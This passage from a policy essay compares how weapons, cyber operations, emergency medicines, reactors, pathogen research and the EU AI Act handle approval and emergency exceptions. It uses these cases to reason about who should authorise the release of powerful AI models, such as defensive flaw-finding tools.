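That division works poorly for defensive deployments. A board with this remit could consider the danger of releasing a flaw-finding model but not the danger of leaving hospitals unprotected, so it would have to treat a badly needed defence like any other release. Yet the best voting rule for the kind of reviewers Sah and Stiglitz describe depends on the size of the benefit. The board could instead estimate the risk and let another body weigh it against the need. That would keep the experts out of strategy, but the other body, probably the White House, would then make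 the actual decision.

### Defenders before everyone else

Other proposals focus on who receives the model first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the main version in *Asymmetry by Design*, which sorts AI capabilities for cybersecurity into three groups by risk. It recommends that developers spread the lower-risk capabilities as widely as possible, control the distribution of medium-risk ones while giving certain defenders priority, and give the highest-risk ones only to selected defenders, an approach IAPS calls "deny by default". In IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, this last group consists of capabilities at the level of a nation state.

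The argument for putting defenders first depends on the head start that Commey modelled. Once a maintainer repairs a flaw, no attacker can use it against people who have installed the repair. An attacker who finds the flaw first may need only one unrepaired copy to succeed.

Whether that reasoning holds depends on the kind of threat. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI could change cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will favour attack or defence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. Defence also seems harder in biology because vaccinating millions of people takes much longer than sending a software fix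 to millions of computers, which can be done in a day. Even if an approver accepts the defenders-first argument for a tool that finds software flaws, the argument may not hold for a tool that designs proteins.

A head start also does little good if defenders don't use it well. Lawfare compares restricted access to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for two years. Too few elderly people were effectively vaccinated when the policy ended, and a wave of deaths followed. Software defenders could repeat the mistake if small organisations never receive the tools or the staff to use them. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise says the benefit of these models depends on deciding quickly which flaws matter most and having an effective process for repairing them. An approver could therefore require applicants for early access to show how they will repair the flaws they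 find, as well as who they are.

Someone also has to choose which defenders get the tools. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends matching tools to each defender's role, helping those with the fewest resources, and giving priority to those who can protect many others. The last two criteria can conflict, because a small hospital may need help most, but a security company that monitors hundreds of clients will protect more people. Giving the tool to a company that guards the hospital satisfies both criteria, if the hospital can afford to hire one.

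Developers have made many of these choices themselves. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that the launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved. IAPS sees a role for the government partly for this reason and partly because developers lack classified intelligence about attackers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has objected to letting the government choose a company's customers, and a government might indeed favour its own agencies. But a developer might also favour its largest clients. Published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain either.

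The defenders-first argument supports giving defenders access first, and perhaps deciding quickly, but it doesn't establish who should approve the release or that anyone may decide alone. A developer could cite it to justify releasing a model to fifty maintainers on its own authority, and a regulator could cite it to justify approving the same release in a week.

### Rival states and the public

A government may learn that a rival state will be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years. It could accept this, threaten sanctions and sabotage, or negotiate an agreement that neither side will deploy without the other's consent. The agreement would probably need a safety clause requiring proof that a system does what its makers intend, and another clause specifying how each side may use it.

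The main argument for such an agreement is that the alternatives are worse. Accepting unilateral deployment lets one state's mistakes endanger everyone, and threats can escalate into war. But an agreement would work only if each side believed the other was complying. Inspectors could monitor data centres, and engineers could build locks that open only with both governments' approval, though it is unclear whether these measures would be enough to convince both sides.

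A defensive purpose sometimes makes negotiation harder. An AI system that searches the world for secret weapons laboratories would protect people from a catastrophe, but it would also spy on every country it searched, which could give those countries grounds for a veto. Repairs to software that rival states both use are easier to negotiate, and the rivals might grant a standing authorisation for them even if they agreed on nothing else.

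*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* goes further than a bargain between two powers. It favours building the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI everywhere, and eventually halting development and deployment worldwide until experts have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. The institute grants that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI, but argues that even sceptics should want the ability to stop, whether or not they would use it now. A halt would presumably also cover defensive deployments of frontier systems, so its effect on defence would depend on how well older models could do the same work.

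An October 2025 statement, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would also give the public a say. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people, until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among a varied group of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

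The two conditions serve different purposes, because scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is but have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. Requiring both gives scientists and the public a veto each, but the statement sets no threshold for either condition. Supporters of a project might call 55% in a poll strong support, and opponents might say that dissent from a tenth of scientists was enough to break a consensus. It is also unclear which countries' publics count when a company in one country could endanger everybody.

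A short statement of principle can leave such details to legislators. The statement applies only to superintelligence, so a ban on its terms would not affect ordinary flaw-finding models. It makes no exception for a superintelligence meant to defend against someone else's. That is consistent if the ban binds every country, but much harder to justify if it binds only those that choose to obey.

### Must the people at risk agree?

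The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". This complaint rests on the familiar moral idea that nobody should expose others to serious danger without their agreement. For example, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if medical students would learn a lot from the operation.

Taken literally, the principle would forbid almost everything. If a deployment endangers a million people, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agree is about one in 22,000. People who drive or run power stations also put strangers at risk without getting each one's consent. Representatives could consent instead, but they would need some claim to speak for the people at risk, and a US agency has little claim to speak for a hospital in Kenya.

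A harder problem arises when a refusal would endanger someone else. Suppose the fifty maintainers use their model to find a flaw in hospital software, and then publish a repair. Attackers can study the repair to work out what the flaw was. Hospitals that install it within a day are safer, but others may need three months because they cannot switch off the equipment, and in the meantime they face more attackers. Letting the slow hospitals block the repair would leave the fast ones exposed to anyone who already knows about the flaw, while publishing it without the slow hospitals' agreement exposes them to a new risk they never accepted. Either choice puts people at risk without their consent.

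One response is to ask what people would choose if they did not know which hospital would treat them. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten hospitals are fast, and that the repair cuts their chance of a serious attack from 2% to 0.5% but raises the chance at slow hospitals from 2% to 5%. The average chance falls from 2% to 0.95%, so people who did not know their hospital would probably want the repair. But this consent is only hypothetical. Patients at the slow hospitals face a 5% chance whatever they might have chosen in a thought experiment, and a developer can always imagine people who would agree with it.

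The slow hospitals can also argue that the maintainers would be endangering them, while it is criminals who endanger the other hospitals. Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. That strengthens the slow hospitals' claim, but surely not without limit, since few people would let ten hospitals block a repair that protected ten thousand others.

The slow hospitals can fairly demand a say over the terms. They could ask for a private warning before publication, engineers to help with installation, or compensation if an attack gets through. A representative with the power to insist on such terms would protect the slow hospitals without leaving the others exposed. If the parties negotiated the terms in advance, they would not have to start discussing them during an attack.

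A discretionary launch raises no such conflict, because refusing it leaves nobody exposed to a threat. The case for requiring consent is therefore strongest for ordinary commercial releases of high-risk systems. Developers could reply with Commey's point that some defenders have no comparable tool until the public release. Whoever represents the people at risk would then need independent evidence about who those defenders are and how long they can wait.

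## How weapons, medicine, nuclear power and pathogen research handle urgent cases

Armed forces, hospitals and nuclear power stations have rules about who must approve dangerous actions, and most of those rules include a separate procedure for emergencies. Some emergency procedures require a more senior official to decide, while others let the person on the spot decide and account for the decision afterwards. The United States has examples of both.

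### Weapons that choose their own targets

The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the department's policy on such weapons in November 2012, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires approval before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use.

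Three officials must agree before the weapon is developed: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Three must also agree before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Each official has a veto, and the weapon still needs all the department's other approvals. The company that supplies the AI has no vote, although Anthropic has disputed the military's use of its model Claude.

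In the first round the officials mostly check plans. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the weapon must stop or prompt its operator for instructions if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. In the second round they check that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

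A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer with consent to deploy a model as a chatbot would need new consent before giving it control of a company's servers.

The three vetoes are not fully independent, because a single working group supports all three officials. Its members come from the officials' own offices and other parts of the department. The director of operational test and evaluation provides partly separate evidence by judging whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met test standards.

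The officials must also check that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the department's responsible-AI plan. A Government Accountability Office audit found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Two months earlier, the office responsible for the plan had filled only three of its ten posts. Officials who depend on that office for advice could easily have formal authority without much real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

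#### The exemption for local defence

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. The most relevant exemption covers weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that come very fast or in very large numbers. An operator must supervise the weapon and be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The weapon may select and engage only equipment, such as an incoming missile, and not people. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles on operations, and certain non-lethal weapons used against equipment.

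According to an article in War on the Rocks, systems that defend bases and ships are exempt because they have existed for decades and the department's existing reviews are enough to keep them safe. On this account, the exemption depends on a long record as well as a defensive purpose, so the developer of a new kind of AI system could not claim an equivalent exemption merely by pointing to a threat. The closest AI counterpart would be a tool that blocks hostile traffic on one hospital's network while an engineer watches. The analogy would not come close to covering a tool that could break into any computer it classified as hostile.

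An exempt weapon still has to pass testing, a legal review and the ordinary procurement process. Department guidance must require officials to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Commanders who want to use the weapon in other ways need specific approval. The exemption therefore works as a standing authorisation with written limits on targets, places and supervision.

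The limits depend on how weapons are classified. According to an analysis in Just Security, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of doctrine and policy alone. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, and it needs no senior review. New instructions to operators could therefore make an exempt weapon autonomous without any change to its hardware.

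CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that people tend to apply the definition to the drone or missile, although the decision to strike may come from software that directs hundreds of drones at once. It proposes that the definition include that software too. Neither change would necessarily cover an AI system that attacks computers, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

#### The waiver for urgent need

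In "cases of urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the two rounds may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The deputy secretary, who outranks the three officials with vetoes, then decides in their place. This may be quicker, but a majority vote among those three could be just as quick and would depend less on one person's judgment.

The waiver leaves in place the directive's separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. However, it has no expiry date, and the directive doesn't define urgent military need or require a published reason or later review of the decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole and notes that it was already in the 2012 policy.

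How often anyone has used it is unclear. In 2019, almost seven years after the procedure was introduced, a Pentagon spokesperson stated that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review, which has two rounds and needs six signatures. Breaking Defense (2023) gives two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon met the criteria for review, or every weapon that did had received a waiver. The public record does not settle which is right. A law that required several approvals for high-risk AI could also go unused if developers could define their systems as outside its scope.

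On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending. A revised text could change the approvers, the exemptions or the waiver, so the 2023 rules are a safe guide to practice only up to summer 2026.

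#### Counting delay as a risk

A more recent order deals with a purely defensive technology. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed a memo to speed up approval of defences against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November that he had issued a corrected version. The memo leaves the rules on when troops may use these defences unchanged. It changes how officials decide whether troops can have them, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes:

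- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.
- If tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim, conditional or time-limited permission while others finish the paperwork.
- One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change has created a new risk.
- Lawyers should review a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
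- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task force.
- If an approver has not replied within 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's front office.

Under the last rule, a request that gets no answer goes to someone more senior rather than being automatically approved or refused. This is a sensible default for a deployment that would be dangerous to approve by accident but is useful enough that it shouldn't be lost to delay.

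The rule on refusals is more doubtful. An official who refuses a request has to sign a written explanation that others can inspect, but ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for one who approves. A busy official may therefore approve a doubtful request to avoid the extra work. Requiring a signed reason for either decision would keep the accountability without favouring approval. Time-limited permission is easier to recommend for AI, at least where a developer can withdraw access, because it makes someone look at the evidence again.

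### Cyber operations: defence and emergency

Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in October 2012, treated offensive and defensive intrusions into foreign computers differently in some respects. The directive was classified, but Edward Snowden leaked it and the *Guardian* published it in 2013. The directive defined defensive operations as those meant to protect the country against imminent threats, ongoing attacks or other malicious activity.

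The likely harm determined who had to approve an operation. The president had to approve any operation, offensive or defensive, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States.

An operation's purpose mattered more when it came to the consent of other countries. The government was supposed to obtain consent from any country where it expected an operation to have effects. If it acted in self-defence, it could notify that country afterwards instead. It could carry out an offensive operation without consent only under a military action the president had approved or with a special exception from him.

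The directive also allowed "emergency cyber actions" when there was no time to reach the president. The secretary of defense, or the head of another agency with suitable powers, could order a defensive operation to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting damage to the country's essential functions. They could do so only if ordinary network defence and law enforcement were too slow or too weak. The action had to be intended to be non-lethal, and its scale and duration could not exceed what the threat required. The official then had to report to the president.

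A government that follows such rules can still be slow. In 2016 Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, prepared to attack the Islamic State group's propaganda network. The *Washington Post* later reported that officials argued heatedly over whether to warn the allied countries where some of the servers were located. Opponents feared a leak, while supporters worried about how an ally would react if it found out on its own.

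President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which is also classified. Paul Ney, the Defense Department's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". The delegation works as a standing authorisation, and Ney's description does not limit it to defence or emergencies. Federal law separately requires the secretary to notify congressional committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, but Congress has no veto over the operation.

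Cyber Command became more active. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, it cut off internet access at a Russian company known for online propaganda, according to the *Washington Post*. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, told senators in 2021 that it had carried out more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 elections. These numbers show that delegation made action easier, but not whether the operations were wise, because the evidence on harms and failures is mostly secret. Presidential Policy Directive 20 is no longer in force, and its successor is classified, so outsiders cannot check the current wording.

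### Emergency medicines and a revoked permission

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both approves medicines and authorises unapproved ones in an emergency, when it accepts weaker evidence. For ordinary approval, a company must provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that its drug works. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may grant an emergency use authorisation if it is reasonable to believe that a product "may be effective" against a serious or life-threatening condition. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

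Before the FDA can use this lower standard to authorise a product, the secretary of health, defense or homeland security must determine that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The health secretary must then declare that the circumstances justify emergency authorisations. A drug company may say that its product is urgently needed, but it does not decide whether an emergency exists.

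Authorisation comes with conditions. Health workers and patients must be told about the product's risks and that it is unapproved, and patients must normally be able to refuse it. The FDA can require companies and hospitals to keep records and report side effects. Authorisation ends when the declaration ends, or earlier if the FDA finds that the product no longer meets the standard.

The FDA used that power to reverse its own decision during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 28 March 2020 it authorised two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, for patients in hospital who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mostly laboratory results and small or anecdotal reports from doctors. President Trump had already promoted the drugs publicly. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, part of the same federal department as the FDA, had requested the authorisation.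 Rick Bright, who led the Authority, later alleged that political appointees had pressed for much wider use, and that he had supported the limited authorisation as a compromise.

Better evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial. Researchers randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. In the final results, 27% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25% of the usual-care group died within 28 days, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers announced in early June that the drug had shown no benefit. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, and cited the lack of effect and the risk of serious heart problems.

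The exception worked as Congress intended, in that the FDA withdrew permission once good evidence was available, but it also exposed patients to a drug that did not help them. The decision-makers did not stand to profit from sales, but they were under political pressure. In withdrawing permission, the FDA relied on a trial that the authorisation had not required. An approver who gives temporary permission for an AI system should therefore ensure that somebody is collecting the evidence that could justify withdrawing it.

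The lower standard can still be demanding. Before authorising Covid-19 vaccines, which millions of healthy people would take, the FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose. It authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020 after a trial with about 44,000 participants. Section 564 does not expire and can be used in other emergencies, but each authorisation depends on a current declaration.

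### One patient who cannot wait

A doctor who wants to give an experimental product to a single patient likely to die without it must normally get prior approval from an institutional review board, a committee that protects people in medical research. FDA regulation 21 CFR 56.104(c) allows the doctor to act first if the patient's life is in danger, no standard acceptable treatment exists, and there is not enough time to get the board's approval. The doctor must report the use to the board within five working days. The board must review any later use of that product at the same institution.

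This exception is small, and other safeguards still apply. For an unapproved drug, the doctor needs the FDA's permission, which officials can give by telephone. The patient must also consent if possible. If the patient cannot communicate and there is no time to find a legal representative, the doctor and an independent physician must both certify the emergency in writing. If there is no time for that, an independent physician reviews the decision within five working days.

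In 2016 doctors in San Diego used the FDA's emergency procedure to treat Tom Patterson's drug-resistant infection with viruses that kill bacteria, and he recovered. Successes attract more attention than failures, so a case like this shows little about how often the procedure helps. The FDA reports that it allows about 99% of requests to use experimental products outside trials, including non-emergency requests. Doctors may ask only in deserving cases, or officials may be reluctant to refuse dying patients.

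Rules that let people act in an emergency and report afterwards are spreading to AI, and the EU AI Act includes clauses for urgent cases. The medical version works because the first use is very small and the second needs approval. A similar rule for a model that finds software flaws could let a developer help one hospital during an attack, report within days, and wait for approval before helping another. The rule would not suit a public release well, because the model may be used a million times on the first day.

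### A reactor operator's discretion

The owner of a nuclear power station must follow the conditions of its licence, including detailed technical specifications for running the reactor. To change them, the owner needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve an amendment. For ordinary amendments, the NRC notifies the public and gives them a chance to comment.

In a nuclear accident, following the plant's licence could make matters worse. In 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC added 10 CFR 50.54(x), which lets a plant depart from its licence if the departure is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no obvious action within the licence would give adequate or equivalent protection. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand. At a reactor that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler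 may approve it instead. The senior operator usually works for the plant but holds a personal licence, which the NRC grants after an examination and can revoke.

If the action departs from the technical specifications, the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical, within one hour at most, and file a written report within 60 days. The NRC publishes notices of such events, so outsiders have a much better chance of spotting misuse than with the Pentagon's waiver. Industry guidance for severe accidents relies on the exception, because workers may have to improvise with portable pumps and generators in ways the licence does not cover.

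A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.91, covers urgent cases that threaten the company's income more than the public's safety. If a plant would have to shut down or reduce power without a quick change to its licence, the NRC can approve the change without prior public notice, provided it raises no significant safety issue. But the NRC will refuse to skip the notice if the company caused the emergency by applying too late. AI regulators could adopt the same rule, so that a developer that finishes its safety tests on Thursday and announces a launch for Friday would not be entitled to a faster review.

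These rules have been stable for decades but may now be changing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026, so the exact wording is worth checking against the revised code.

### Experiments that can usually wait

Some virologists alter dangerous pathogens to learn which changes would make the pathogens spread more easily. This research might help people prepare for a pandemic, but it might also cause one if an altered pathogen escaped. Most of these experiments are optional in the short term because nobody is relying on them for immediate protection.

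From 2017 the US health department had a procedure for funding experiments likely to create or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. After an ordinary scientific review, a panel from across the department assessed the risks and benefits. It asked, among other things, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well. The funding agency then made the final decision. The panel's advice was not binding, but an agency that ignored it would have taken a considerable political risk.

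By early 2023 the department had reviewed only three projects, according to the Government Accountability Office, which criticised it for failing to explain what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen. As with autonomous weapons, the review was strict, but the rule for deciding which projects needed it was vague.

In an earlier pause, which began in October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The head of a funding agency could exempt individual projects that were "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". That December the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let scientists resume some defensive research that the pause had stopped along with optional work. They were adapting MERS to infect mice so that they could test treatments for a disease that was already killing people.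 The official who granted the exemption also led the agency that funded the work.

A broader federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his science office had revised or replaced that policy. The order gave the office 120 days and allowed the government to bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. By July the NIH had suspended dozens of projects, some of them on tuberculosis. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

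A pause is the cautious choice for a discretionary experiment, but it needs a clear boundary and a date for the next decision. Otherwise scientists cannot tell what is forbidden, and work on an existing disease may stop for as long as the decision is delayed. The federal review also largely excluded privately funded work, because the government's power came from its grants. An AI review tied only to government contracts would leave a similar gap.

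### The rules side by side

The approvers and reporting duties differ more than the word "emergency" suggests.

| Rule | Who approves the ordinary case | Who approves the urgent case | What happens afterwards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 | Three senior officials before development, three before fielding | The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review | The waiver itself requires no report | 2023 text; update due September 2026 |
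| Local defence under the same directive | Ordinary procurement officials, with no senior review | The same; an operator supervises each use | Use outside the exemption needs specific approval | As above |
| Cyber operations, Directive 20 | The president, if significant consequences are likely | The defense secretary or an agency head, for defence only | Report to the president | Replaced in 2018 by a classified memorandum |
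| Emergency medicines, section 564 | The FDA, on substantial evidence | The FDA, on weaker evidence, after a declaration by the health secretary | Monitoring; the FDA can revoke | Law with no expiry date |
| Experimental product for one patient, 21 CFR 56.104(c) | A review board, with FDA permission for a drug | The doctor, with FDA permission for a drug | Report to the board within five working days | Long-standing regulation |
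| Reactors, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The NRC | A licensed senior operator | Notice within one hour, written report within 60 days | Long-standing; NRC rules under revision |
| Enhanced pathogens | The funding agency, after departmental review | Under the 2014 pause, the head of the funding agency | No general reporting rule for exemptions | Dangerous work suspended in May 2025 pending a new policy |

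Most of these rules change who must approve an action in urgent cases, but few remove the need for approval. The most permissive exceptions tend to cover the smallest actions. A doctor can act alone for one patient, and a cyber commander facing an imminent attack could do only what the threat required. The Pentagon's waiver doesn't fit this pattern well, because one official can use it to put a whole new class of weapon into service.

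### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A doctor who misjudges an emergency harms one patient, who also had the most to gain from treatment, while a mistake with a widely available AI model could harm people who never used it, in countries whose governments nobody consulted. Nuclear accidents can cross borders too, but a reactor operator who departs from the licence in an emergency is trying to control an existing hazard, whereas releasing a powerful model may add a new one. The rule allowing such departures is therefore a better precedent for letting an engineer shut down a misbehaving model, even if that breaches the developer's contracts with customers, than for letting the engineer launch one.

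The FDA could stop hospitals from giving hydroxychloroquine to new patients, but it could not reverse the drug's effects on those who had already taken it. A developer can similarly withdraw restricted access to a model, but published weights, like an escaped virus, cannot be recalled. The pathogen rules are a better guide for published weights because they require review before the experiment.

Doctors broadly agree that a large randomised trial showing no effect on deaths is a reason to stop using a drug, and reactor operators have measured limits for temperature and pressure. AI developers have tests for particular dangerous capabilities, but there is no accepted level of performance at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Medicine's lower standard for emergencies is therefore hard to copy, because nobody has agreed on the ordinary standard for AI. Failures are also harder to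 notice than in hospitals, which count deaths, because a company may never learn that an intruder used its model.

*Profit.* FDA officials do not earn more if a drug sells well, and Pentagon officials do not earn more if a weapon they approved is fielded or sold to an ally. They have other biases, as the pressure over hydroxychloroquine and the military's desire for weapons show. An AI developer that approves its own launch has those biases and a direct financial interest too. Even a reactor operator, the closest parallel to a company employee with emergency powers, needs a personal licence from the regulator and must report within an hour. An AI company that wanted similar discretion could start by accepting both conditions.

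## What AI law requires before deployment, and its exceptions for urgency

Unlike new medicines and reactors, most AI products don't need a regulator's approval before anyone uses them, even under the European Union's detailed AI Act. The Act requires outside consent for a few uses, with two exceptions for emergencies. US law mostly requires developers to disclose information, while China requires something close to a licence for AI services offered to the public.

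### Europe's "high-risk" systems

The AI Act has its own definition of "high-risk", based on what a system is for. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applicants and ranking emergency calls. It is also high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain products, such as lifts, that already need an outside inspection. A model that finds software flaws isn't covered by Annex III merely because it could cause a disaster.

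Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a "conformity assessment", which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data and testing. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in a database and starts selling. The only Annex III systems that may need an assessment by an outside body are biometric ones, such as those that identify faces, although the Commission can extend that requirement to others.

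A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is on the list. It must then document that conclusion and register the system, but it is exempt from the other requirements for high-risk systems. Officials can later ask to see the document. As with the "defensive" label, the party that applies the classification benefits from it.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, much as a modified autonomous weapon needs new approval from the Pentagon. However, if a system keeps learning, changes that its provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles a standing authorisation, except that a provider that does its own assessment is also authorising its own changes.

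The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a stricter check for some systems. It makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for certain assessments before launch, including those of high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office must delegate the work to outside bodies, which the provider pays directly. Few frontier developers will probably encounter this check, because few uses need an outside assessment.

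### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The main effect of the Omnibus was delay. Its stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk rules for uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
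| At least one supervised testing scheme, or "sandbox", in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. It did not change the limits on police face recognition, which have applied since February 2025. It also did not change Article 46, the emergency exception for high-risk systems, or Article 93, on general-purpose models. Article 46 is therefore already in force, but the requirement it makes an exception to and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not yet apply.

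Under a further exemption, a provider that lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes that design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a purely commercial reason to rush a product to market in November 2027.

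### Live face recognition by the police

Some camera systems compare the faces of people in a street with a database as they walk past. Article 5 forbids the police to use live identification of this kind in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for missing people, or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack
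- finding suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions narrow. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use any of them, and that law may be stricter than the Act.

Even then, the police need prior authorisation for each use, from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. The approver must have evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate, and must limit the use to a particular period, area and group of people. The duty to obtain authorisation falls on the police as users of the system, not on the company that built the cameras.

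In an urgent case the police may start first, provided they request authorisation within 24 hours. Recital 35, in the Act's explanatory preamble, limits urgency to cases where the need makes it "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain authorisation first (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*). A country with a judge on call all night would therefore have few urgent cases. If the judge refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete the data, results and outputs, so they have little to gain from starting early on a weak case.

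The 24-hour limit applies to the request for authorisation, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the court's reply. Unless national law sets one, an unauthorised search could run for days while a slow court decides. A better rule would end the search automatically if the court had not approved it within a fixed time.

Even in urgent cases, the police must assess in advance how the system will affect people's rights. Urgency only lets them register the system late. They must also report each use to two national authorities, which send the Commission annual figures that include how courts decided requests for authorisation. Those figures should make overuse of the urgent procedure easier to notice than overuse of the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons.

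### A flood in January 2028

Suppose a river is about to flood a town in January 2028, after the postponed rules take effect. The regional civil-protection authority wants an AI system that ranks emergency calls, so that rescue boats go first to the people in most danger. The supplier has just finished the system but hasn't completed its conformity assessment. Ranking emergency calls is an Annex III use, so the supplier cannot lawfully sell the system in the ordinary way. Article 46 would apply as follows.

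1. If forecasters give several days' warning, the supplier or the civil-protection authority can ask a market surveillance authority for temporary permission. This is the national regulator that enforces the Act. It may grant permission for exceptional reasons, which include public security and the protection of life. The permission covers one country for a limited period, while the supplier completes the assessment.
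2. If the river rises overnight, the civil-protection authority may start using the system without permission. It must then request permission during or after the use, "without undue delay". Only police and civil-protection authorities have this power. The supplier can't use it, and neither can a hospital.
3. The regulator examines the system. It may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the ordinary requirements for high-risk AI.
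4. If it gives permission, it must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission stands. If somebody does object, the Commission consults those involved and decides, and the regulator must withdraw a permission that the Commission considers unjustified.
5. If the regulator refuses, the civil-protection authority must stop using the system immediately and discard its results and outputs.

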